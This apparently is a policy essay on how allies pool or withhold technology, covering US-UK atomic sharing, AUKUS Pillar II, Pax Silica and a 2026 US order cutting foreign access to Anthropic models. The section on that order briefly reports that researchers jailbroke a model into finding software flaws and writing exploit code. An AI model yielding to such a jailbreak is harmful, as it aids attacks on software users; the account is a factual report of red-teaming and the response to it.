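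Cooperation between the United States and Britain survived where the Americans needed something. From July 1946 the two countries split new uranium ore equally, so Britain accumulated ore it could not yet use while the American programme ran short. A new arrangement in January 1948 gave most of the ore to the United States. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so the United States no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. Britain was to receive information in nine agreed areas, but the Americans shared less than it wanted.

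The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but the greater threat was not enough to make the United States and Britain pool their nuclear technology. Britain pressed for complete collaboration. In February 1950, however, the authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, as a Soviet spy, and the talks made no progress after that. Donald Maclean, who had been in charge of atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951. Britain continued alone and tested its own bomb in October 1952. Brown thinks it did so partly because of the Soviet threat, but also because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power.

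American officials did see advantages in telling allies more. A list of aims in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* included helping allies to plan their own defence, making them readier to support the United States in a crisis, and maintaining the supply of uranium. But the large change came only after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Eisenhower to suggest "pooling our efforts". Within weeks they had met in Washington and issued the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957, The American Presidency Project), in which they called national self-sufficiency "out of date".

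Eisenhower still had to persuade Congress to change the law. The New York Times expected a stiff fight and thought Sputnik was indirectly helping his administration, according to an October 1957 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, and the next day the two governments signed a broad agreement to exchange weapons information and materials. Eisenhower (1958), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom*, repeated his view that it was "wasteful in the extreme" for allies to spend money and talent solving problems their friends had already solved.

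The Soviet Union was the rival in 1946, when the United States hoarded its knowledge, and it was still the rival later, when the United States shared that knowledge, so rivalry alone cannot explain the change. Rivalry made pooling more valuable, because the allies could build up their strength faster, but it also made secrecy more valuable, because a leak would help a dangerous enemy.

By 1958 the United States had less to lose from a leak and more to gain from Britain. The Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1949 and tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1953. Britain already had its own nuclear weapons, so sharing would not create a new nuclear power. When the British described their designs, American experts concluded that some of the advances would be useful to the United States.

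Within a year of the British agreement, the United States also signed agreements with six other NATO allies (Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey), but these were more restricted. Turkey bordered the Soviet Union and so faced a more immediate threat than Britain did. A partner's ability to contribute therefore seems to have mattered more than the danger it faced.

Macmillan and Eisenhower's wartime friendship may also have helped. Because so many circumstances changed, we cannot tell from this one case which was decisive. But if the pattern holds for AI, the United States will be least willing to share technology in which it leads, especially with allies that have little to offer in return, and more willing as its lead shrinks. Rivalry would then produce the most pooling between partners who each have something the other lacks, as in chip-making.

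### AUKUS Pillar II

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is for the three countries to develop other advanced military technology together. It covers undersea systems, quantum technology, AI and autonomy, cyber operations, electronic warfare, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them.

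The three leaders did not mention China when they announced AUKUS. Anonymous American officials said it was meant to counter China's forces in the region, and most observers agree. The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament it was not meant to be adversarial towards any other power. Beijing accused the partners of a "cold-war mentality" and said the pact could seriously damage peace in the region.

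American law was again an obstacle. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations required US companies to get a licence before sharing most military technology with foreigners, even close allies. Since September 2024 the United States has exempted trade among approved users in the three countries, and Australia and Britain have eased their own rules. Some of the most sensitive technologies are excluded and still need a licence. The exemption removes paperwork, but it does not oblige any government or company to share technology, and it does not fund joint projects.

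The partners had some early success in sharing AI, though it was only a trial. In April 2023, at Upavon in England, they used a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles to find and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during the flights.

The AUKUS partners announced their first "signature project" on 30 May 2026, more than four and a half years after the pact began. *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says it is the first project the partners have formally designated under Pillar II. They will develop sensors, weapons and other equipment for undersea drones, with the first deliveries due in 2027. Planned uses include surveillance, strikes, carrying supplies and protecting seabed cables and pipelines. Britain is contributing more than £150 million.

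The sharpest official criticism came from one of the ministers who announced it, the British defence secretary, John Healey. "For too long with AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little," he said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), adding that this had now changed. Defence Technology Review's *AUKUS Pillar II tees off on USVs* (2026) pointed out that industry had also struggled to see where it could take part. The partners had been narrowing their aims for some months. In a joint statement in February, published as the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026), ministers said they wanted faster projects that would meet "near-term warfighting objectives".

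The same rivalry lies behind both pillars, but Pillar I has advanced much further. The first American sailors were due to begin arriving in Western Australia later in 2026, and Britain had begun building four reactors for the new submarines. Australia plans to invest up to $5 billion at one naval base, $8 billion at one shipyard and $21 billion at another. It is much smaller than the United States, so a simple free-riding model would predict that it pays little. But it will get submarines and shipyards of its own, the sort of private benefit that Olson and Zeckhauser expected would lead allies to contribute. Until May 2026, Pillar II offered its members a long list of subjects but no specific product that any of them could count on receiving.

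Pillar II also gives the partners little access to frontier AI. Defence ministries can share drones, sensors and the AI models trained for them. But American companies own the most capable general-purpose models, and an agreement between the three ministries does not by itself give Australia or Britain a share of them.

AUKUS also shows that pooling within a small group can exclude other allies. Australia cancelled a submarine contract with France to join, and gave the French government only a few hours' notice. American officials called the transfer of submarine reactor technology to Australia a one-off. In 2020 the United States had reportedly refused to help South Korea acquire nuclear-powered submarines because it feared the spread of nuclear technology, even though South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and is closer to China than Australia is.

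### The network of AI safety institutes

Allies can also share technology for reasons that have little to do with a rival. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, brought together government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their stated aim was to develop a common scientific understanding of AI risks and better ways to test models. Kenya and Singapore have no defence treaty with the United States, so membership was not limited to US treaty allies.

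It immediately produced a modest first result. Members ran a joint trial on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, and found that small differences in method could change test results. They also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

Both obstacles to pooling were weak here. Testers who used a published model did not have to reveal secrets, and the testing cost very little compared with a submarine or a frontier model. A country can still free ride by reading published methods without paying for the research. But a government that runs its own tests also gains skilled staff and learns more about the models its citizens use.

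Security concerns have since become more prominent. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced its own with CAISI, whose duties include assessing rival countries' AI systems. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. The results are relevant to concerns about misuse and also show how far its Chinese developer has advanced.

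China was not among the founders, although it has leading models and researchers who study their risks. A group concerned only with safety would have had good reason to include it. Distrust of China therefore probably influenced who could join, but it does not explain why the members wanted to compare their tests.

### Market size, profit and pressure

Rhodium Group argues that Chinese companies benefit from scale. Their vast protected home market and enormous factories let them sell more, spread their fixed costs over more units, charge less and put more money into research. No single Western market, including the American one, is big enough to give its companies the same advantage. Rhodium Group concludes that allies can compete only by combining their demand and production until they reach "China scale". It suggests common security standards for networks and connected devices, which would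 keep out Chinese suppliers and guarantee allied companies a large market.

This argument is partly about rivalry, because Rhodium Group also fears that Beijing could cut off critical supplies or gain access to sensitive data. But the economic argument would still apply if China were friendly. European governments created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers, even though the United States was their main ally. Europeans might likewise want to share the cost of training frontier models even if their only competitors were American.

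The market-size argument has its own free-riding problem. A European factory gains if it buys cheaper Chinese magnets while other buyers pay extra to keep an allied supplier in business. If enough buyers do this, the allied supplier fails. Rhodium Group hopes a shared fear of cyberattacks will help hold a coalition together, but it doubts that governments will readily give up sovereignty in return for American technology. Those doubts have grown since an American export-control measure in June 2026 abruptly shut off Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic.

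Commercial interest explains much of allies' access to American AI. Companies such as Microsoft want foreign customers whether or not China is a rival. The same interest works against joint export controls, because Nvidia and ASML earn less when their governments stop them from selling to China. Governments also want their agreements to create jobs, which Healey listed among the benefits of AUKUS.

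Pressure from the strongest ally best explains some export controls, including those on ASML's most advanced machines. Olson and Zeckhauser expected smaller allies to have the advantage in bargaining, because a large state cannot credibly threaten to abandon them to a common enemy. This is less true of AI and chips, because Washington can deny a country advanced chips, or apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to its companies, without leaving it undefended. But pressure does not explain AUKUS well, since Australia itself asked for help with submarines.

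If China ceased to be a rival, joint controls on chips and chip-making machines would lose their main purpose. The case for expensive new mines and refineries, including those the Pax Silica partners want, would weaken, although depending on a single supplier would still be risky. Britain would still want undersea drones because of Russia, American companies would still sell their models abroad, and safety institutes would still have reason to compare their tests. Europeans would still worry about depending on the United States.

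Rivalry with China therefore explains what allies refuse to sell much better than it explains what they share with one another. No group of allied governments has trained a frontier model together, even though training is so expensive that the four premises should apply most strongly to joint development. The United States can do without partners at this stage, and the allies that need partners have little compute to contribute.

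## What the Pax Silica partners have agreed

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that wants to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. The US State Department launched it in December 2025. Governments have since signed three texts under its name: a founding declaration, a statement on the opportunities of AI, and a declaration on protecting technology and infrastructure. None of them is a treaty, and together they oblige the signatories to do very little.

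### The founding declaration

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, gives the full text. Much of it sets out what the signatories "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". They encourage partnerships on nearly every part of the supply chain, from mineral refining to frontier models, and believe that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies". They also want to protect private investment from dumping, which means selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices. Their firmest undertaking is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which a government can honor by trying even if it fails. The declaration has no budget, deadline or penalty.

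The declaration covers almost every form of pooling but does not commit members to any of the cooperation it describes. Members could invest in mines together, sell one another chips and models, or develop models jointly. They also acknowledge the importance of cooperating when they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, which is a mild form of common denial.

Pax Silica's planned work is narrower and aims mainly at securing inputs. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said in January 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that projects would concentrate on industrial capacity, such as refineries and chip factories, and on moving goods quickly between countries. A few members would try out each project before the others joined, and private companies would run the projects.

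NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version of the declaration as the complete text. In that version, the members wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", complained of "state-backed overcapacity" and sought to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", a phrase that American officials use mainly for China. The signed text, which Japan published with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), calls the dependencies "excessive" and does not mention state backing or countries of concern. It also omits a sentence praising President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy. Neither document shows who wanted the changes. Most likely, the American drafters had China in mind and some partners preferred not to say so.

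### Who has signed

Reports disagree about the membership, partly because they confuse attending a summit with signing a text. The official announcements support the following list.

| Date | Text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Founding declaration | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Founding declaration | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
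| 20 February 2026 | Founding declaration | India |
| By late June 2026 | Founding declaration | The EU, the Netherlands, Finland, Greece, Sweden, Kazakhstan and others |
| June 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | 35 countries and regions, some of them not members |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | The seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India |

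The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates both attended the December summit, but the Emirates signed a month later and the Netherlands in June. NE Global counted both among the first signatories. Because the Emirates signed after the summit, it is a founding member only in a loose sense.

The June enlargement was the largest. The State Department named ten new members in one week that month, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August. Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group includes 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two counts agree if Taiwan, a guest at the first summit, takes part without having signed.

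The EU joined only after a dispute. In March 2026 France blocked the European Commission from opening negotiations, Agence Europe reported in *Semiconductors*. France was the most vocal sceptic and portrayed the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. Some governments also feared that Washington would try to divide the EU's members, and Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that the American National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position.

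To win the governments over, the Commission assured them in writing that the declaration was "not legally binding", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It also assured them that the declaration would leave the EU free to regulate as it liked and would not affect European export controls or foreign investment screening. The Commission would also ask Washington to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions.

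Ambassadors from the member states approved these terms on 3 June. A Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The Commission announced the signature on 25 June, which probably explains why reports give different dates. The EU signed in the same month that the American export-control measure shut off Fable 5.

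### The statement on AI opportunity

At the June summit in Washington, 35 governments signed a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, though some reports treat all 35 as members. Estonia signed it and became an observer. Bahrain's ambassador signed too, although Pax Silica had not admitted Bahrain, as Middle East AI News reported in *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

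The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is worded even more loosely than the founding declaration. Signatories "support", "aim", "plan" and "seek", and they will "explore opportunities" to export AI systems together. They plan joint research on energy, critical minerals and chips, and want venture capital to move more easily across borders. They also favour light regulation of AI.

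Of the ways allies can pool technology, the statement comes closest to giving one another access to it. Its signatories intend to help companies expand access to compute and improve open and closed models. But it does not specify how much compute anyone would receive, from whom or at what price. The governments could hardly have promised much, since companies such as Microsoft and Google own most of the compute. A country that signed in the hope of getting chips still has to buy them, and the United States can still refuse an export licence.

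### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members, none of them an EU government, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to follow within about a week, according to the Financial Times, as cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

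Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration with the State Department's announcement. Both use "super intelligence" where most people would say AI, because the Trump administration adopted that term in September. According to a footnote, the term means artificial intelligence for some signatories. The declaration is about ordinary AI supply chains, not specifically AI that far exceeds human ability.

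The partners' main achievement is a shared definition of what they should protect. Helberg had said in January that they needed one before they could integrate their supply chains. Without it, he warned, Americans might discover that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port.

The definition of sensitive technologies covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that are essential to AI supply chains, as well as the means of producing them. Such a technology is sensitive if it meets either of two tests:

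- "Hostile actors" could gain a real military or intelligence edge from it, or too much economic power over the signatories, whether they got it by theft, by "illicit transfer" or in some other way.
- Its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously endanger the signatories' economic and national security.

An advanced lithography machine and the secret weights of a frontier model both easily qualify. Distillation is harder to classify because signatories could disagree about whether it is an "illicit transfer".

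The signatories could also disagree about who is hostile, because the declaration does not define "hostile actors". The United States might apply the phrase to any company with links to the Chinese military, while another signatory might apply it only to hackers and smugglers. The vagueness let ten governments with different policies towards China sign the same declaration, but it also means that none of them has agreed to refuse a sale to any particular buyer.

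The declaration defines critical infrastructure just as broadly, to include ports, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption or hostile control of this infrastructure, and about leaks of the data that passes through it.

Signatories "affirm" that safeguarding all this is a shared endeavour. The only specific step on which they have resolved is to set up working groups, and even the list of groups appears only in the State Department's announcement. It proposes five:

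- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI.

The announcement does not explain what a safe harbour or a hub would be. The Korea JoongAng Daily article *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* says one group's task is to create economic hubs that attract AI investment.

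The San Francisco Declaration is a first step towards jointly restricting what hostile buyers can get. Members have agreed on the kinds of things they want to keep from such buyers and on the importance of cooperating when they enforce their own rules, but they have not adopted a common list of products or buyers. On the same day, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, as Tseng reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). The rule has legal force, and the United States did not need the other nine signatories' agreement to issue it.

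### Is rivalry with China the motive?

None of the texts names China. The American broadcaster VOA reported that the State Department, when it launched Pax Silica, said the group was not meant to isolate any one country. Helberg told the Hudson Institute that Pax Silica was "actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". He wanted American companies to have reliable minerals, factories and transport at a competitive price.

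In the same speech, however, Helberg repeated Trump's promise that "we will win the AI race". He said this meant having the best technology, making American systems the world's default and securing the supply chains behind them. He complained of "a country" with a long record of dumping goods to drive competitors out of business, and said that China's export controls had made companies examine their suppliers properly. When a reporter said he seemed to be avoiding the subject of China, he replied that they had spent at least half the conversation on it.

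The two accounts are compatible, because a government can want reliable supplies in any case and want them more urgently when the main supplier is a rival. The Hungarian Institute of International Affairs (HIIA) reads the founding declaration as a response to China's dominance, above all in rare earths, and that is hard to dispute. If Australia had held almost 90% of the world's refining, the United States might still have wanted a second source, but it probably would not have written about hostile actors.

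The case is weaker for the other members. The European Commission wanted assurances about American chips, so it joined partly to protect itself from American export controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, spoke of opportunities for the Dutch economy and a stronger trading position, though he also mentioned economic security in a troubled world (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026).

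American pressure may have played a part too. Helberg called Trump's tariffs "probably our biggest source of leverage" in bringing countries in, and said that talks on preferential market access had grown out of renegotiating trade deals. But the administration was trying to attract allies while alienating them with tariffs and with its rhetoric about Greenland and Canada, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026), which covered a congressional hearing in February 2026.

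China is probably the main reason the United States created Pax Silica, but it is much less clear that China is why others joined. Several wanted American chips and customers, which they would want even without a Chinese rival.

### Beijing's answer

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded the day after the San Francisco signing. She called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings". She said all parties should develop and govern AI together.

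The charge that the group is exclusive has some force, since it is devoted to the AI supply chain but does not include China, which refines most of the minerals that chain uses. The signing took place days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Korea JoongAng Daily reported that many saw it as an attempt to build a bloc without China. An unnamed source cautioned the newspaper against reading too much into the text, which does not single out China.

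The complaint about ideology is weaker because the members do not share an ideology. China's own mineral restrictions have also given other countries a practical reason to look for new suppliers, although Beijing can reply that the American chip controls came first.

This is a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures make the other less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. A refinery in an allied country protects the members from a Chinese embargo. It also weakens one of China's few ways to make Washington relax its chip controls, which gives Beijing a reason to use that leverage while it lasts.

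### Is it a coalition of democracies?

Most members of Pax Silica are democracies, but a country does not have to be one to join. Of the ten San Francisco signatories, only the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are democracies within the American system of defence treaties. India and Israel are democracies outside it, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies with unelected rulers. Kazakhstan, also not a democracy, joined in June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Canada, a democracy and a treaty ally, was a guest at the first summit but had not joined by the summer of 2026.

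The word "democracy" appears in none of the three texts. They refer to "trusted" or "aligned" partners, and the values named in the AI opportunity statement are entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law. Some officials have linked the group to democracy. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said his country was taking the lead "together with other democratic countries", in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Helberg spoke of democratic innovation at India's signing ceremony, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026).

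Helberg's usual description of Pax Silica is more accurate. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he called it a coalition of "the world's most technologically advanced economies". At the Hudson Institute, he spoke of "capable partners" and rejected a "purity test" for countries that had done business with China, saying the United States would quickly run out of friends if it applied one. When a reporter asked about mineral-rich countries with good relations with Beijing, including Kazakhstan, he answered that minerals were much less sensitive than chip-making, so Washington could accept different partners for different purposes.

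The Gulf states have money and want chips. Bean reports that Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Emirates, is to contribute to a Pax Silica fund alongside Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has offered a system that would continuously show where the American chips in its data centres are, who controls them and how customers use them. If it worked, the system could reduce the risk that chips or computing time reached China, but the Emirates' government would still not be answerable to voters.

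A government may have good reasons to work with the Emirates or Kazakhstan. But it cannot justify Pax Silica simply by saying that democracies should control advanced AI, because the group promises to try to give all its trusted partners access to that technology.

### Weak obligations, missing incentives and different views of China

Bean lists the common criticisms that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best available forum of its kind. Because Washington makes separate arrangements with each partner, it can draw on Singapore's skill in running ports without requiring Singapore to take part in mining.

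The weak obligations also made the group easier to join. The Commission's assurances to EU governments relied on the declaration being non-binding, and France had resisted even so. A treaty with common export controls would have had fewer members, and perhaps no European ones.

After the June summit, Bean found few results beyond the AI opportunity statement. These included a teaching initiative with Stanford University and a pilot project in Panama to modernise ports and customs, which could also help officials track shipments of AI chips. The group had plans for an industrial park in the Philippines and for the investment fund, but no firm public-private partnerships to carry out its aims. Bean wanted to see investments, purchase agreements for minerals or new construction by the first anniversary, in December 2026.

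Purchase agreements would counter free riding by guaranteeing new refineries customers even when Chinese metal is cheaper. Helberg mentioned in January that members could also set "dependency caps", presumably limits on how much they buy from a single source, and lower them over time. None of the signed texts contains a cap, a minimum price or a promise to buy anything. Bean warns that the approach will suffer if partners see no clear benefits, and titled a separate article *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*.

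The members also disagree about how far to restrict trade with China. On the trip when he announced Dutch membership, Sjoerdsma also lobbied against the MATCH Act and its limits on ASML's business in China. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, was in Beijing on the day Helberg spoke at the Hudson Institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the Emirates was increasingly working with China on AI and that Americans were worried about India's dependence on Chinese technology.

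US policy is inconsistent, since Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That makes it harder to persuade the Dutch government that ASML should give up Chinese customers for the sake of the Pax Silica group.

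## When the leading ally withholds its models

Pax Silica's members promised to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. On 12 June 2026, six months after the first seven countries signed, the US government cut its partners off from Anthropic's two most capable models.

An ally is dependent when it relies on a capability that its provider can withdraw. Ordinary trade rarely creates this kind of dependence. A country that imports wheat can store it or find another seller, and the seller cannot take back wheat it has delivered. The developer of a closed AI model, however, can end access within minutes. Full self-sufficiency would remove this risk, but it would require making every part of the supply chain at home, which not even the United States does.

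Supporters of technological sovereignty usually want their countries to control enough of the models, data centres and data behind essential services that no foreign government can switch those services off.

How much a country should pay for a substitute model depends on how likely a cut-off is and how good the substitute would be. Suppose that losing a model for three weeks costs a country $300 million if it has no substitute ready and $100 million if it has one. If such a cut-off happens once every four years, a substitute saves an average of $50 million a year and is worth buying if it costs less than that annually. A government could therefore reasonably rely on American AI alone for office work but keep a substitute for its hospitals, where losing access would do more harm.

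### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets trusted organisations use its models to find and repair software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

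Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a security threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the threat.

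The letter required a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export", so Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government had never used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

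Export law fits closed models badly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that when a foreigner uses a closed model, the weights stay in the United States and only access crosses the border. Lawyers still dispute whether providing that access counts as an export.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Their foreign employees could use it too, but no foreign institution was on the list. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless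 programming requests.

OpenAI faced similar restrictions on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. The government had to approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

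### Fear of China or fear of hackers?

The government's stated concern was misuse. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks.

A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Such a group could have used the model for attacks or distilled it. But the source did not identify the group or explain how it gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

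The Amazon jailbreak itself would have given China little. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also reported that CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

An order based on nationality was a strange response to either fear, since Anthropic already prohibited use from within China and an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. The most likely reason for the choice is legal. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary testing system and explicitly barred mandatory licensing of models, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted, but export law gave the Commerce Department a compulsory power it could use the same day. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls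 on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) considers it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls to do so. The restrictions on GPT-5.6, which also kept out most Americans, fit this reading.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. A grudge alone is unlikely to explain the order, given the treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

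The government most likely acted because it feared that anyone might misuse the models, and fear of China may have added urgency. Allies lost access because of the legal tool the government chose and because it prioritized protecting American systems. As with atomic secrets in 1946, a security scare led Washington to withhold a technology from allies as well as rivals.

### Allied reactions

Britain asked for an exemption at once. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model, according to the MP Al Carns. The New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) quoted an American official who called an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that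 a source had told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of getting one.

The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, described the order as a wake-up call, and his rival Gabriel Attal compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The French AI and Digital Council said the threat of an American "kill switch" had become real. A few Europeans were less troubled, including Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, who thought Europe was better off without models that posed such risks to cybersecurity.

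Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should be part of the decision-making process, so that they all apply similar controls rather than having controls imposed on them. The Emirates had expected quick access to Nvidia's best chips after Trump's visit in 2025, but had to wait until that November for the Commerce Department to authorise 35,000 of them for the Emirati company G42, according to Just Security.

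The immediate damage was small. AI Frontiers argued that most European businesses could do the same work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model. But GPT-5.5 is American too, and a week after the article, the US government restricted its successor. A second American supplier helps a customer in a dispute with one company, but gives little protection if US policy changes.

The order also undermined Washington's own plans. Brookings pointed out that the United States cannot export a complete package of American AI if it refuses to sell foreigners the best models. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy".

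### What allies have been able to use since

Foreign companies and the general public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Access to the less restricted Mythos models took longer. Allied governments needed their specialists to examine these models early enough to repair their own systems. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute (AISI) for this, and the EU relies on its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
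|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it that month | No access |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | Tested Mythos 5 from September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release | Received it about a week after launch |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |

Sources disagree about whether the June order took Mythos away from ENISA or only delayed it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counted the agency among the users cut off. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic proposed access in late May, but months of argument over its terms followed. A delay is more likely, since The Next Web also reported that ENISA's access was still under negotiation just before the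 order.

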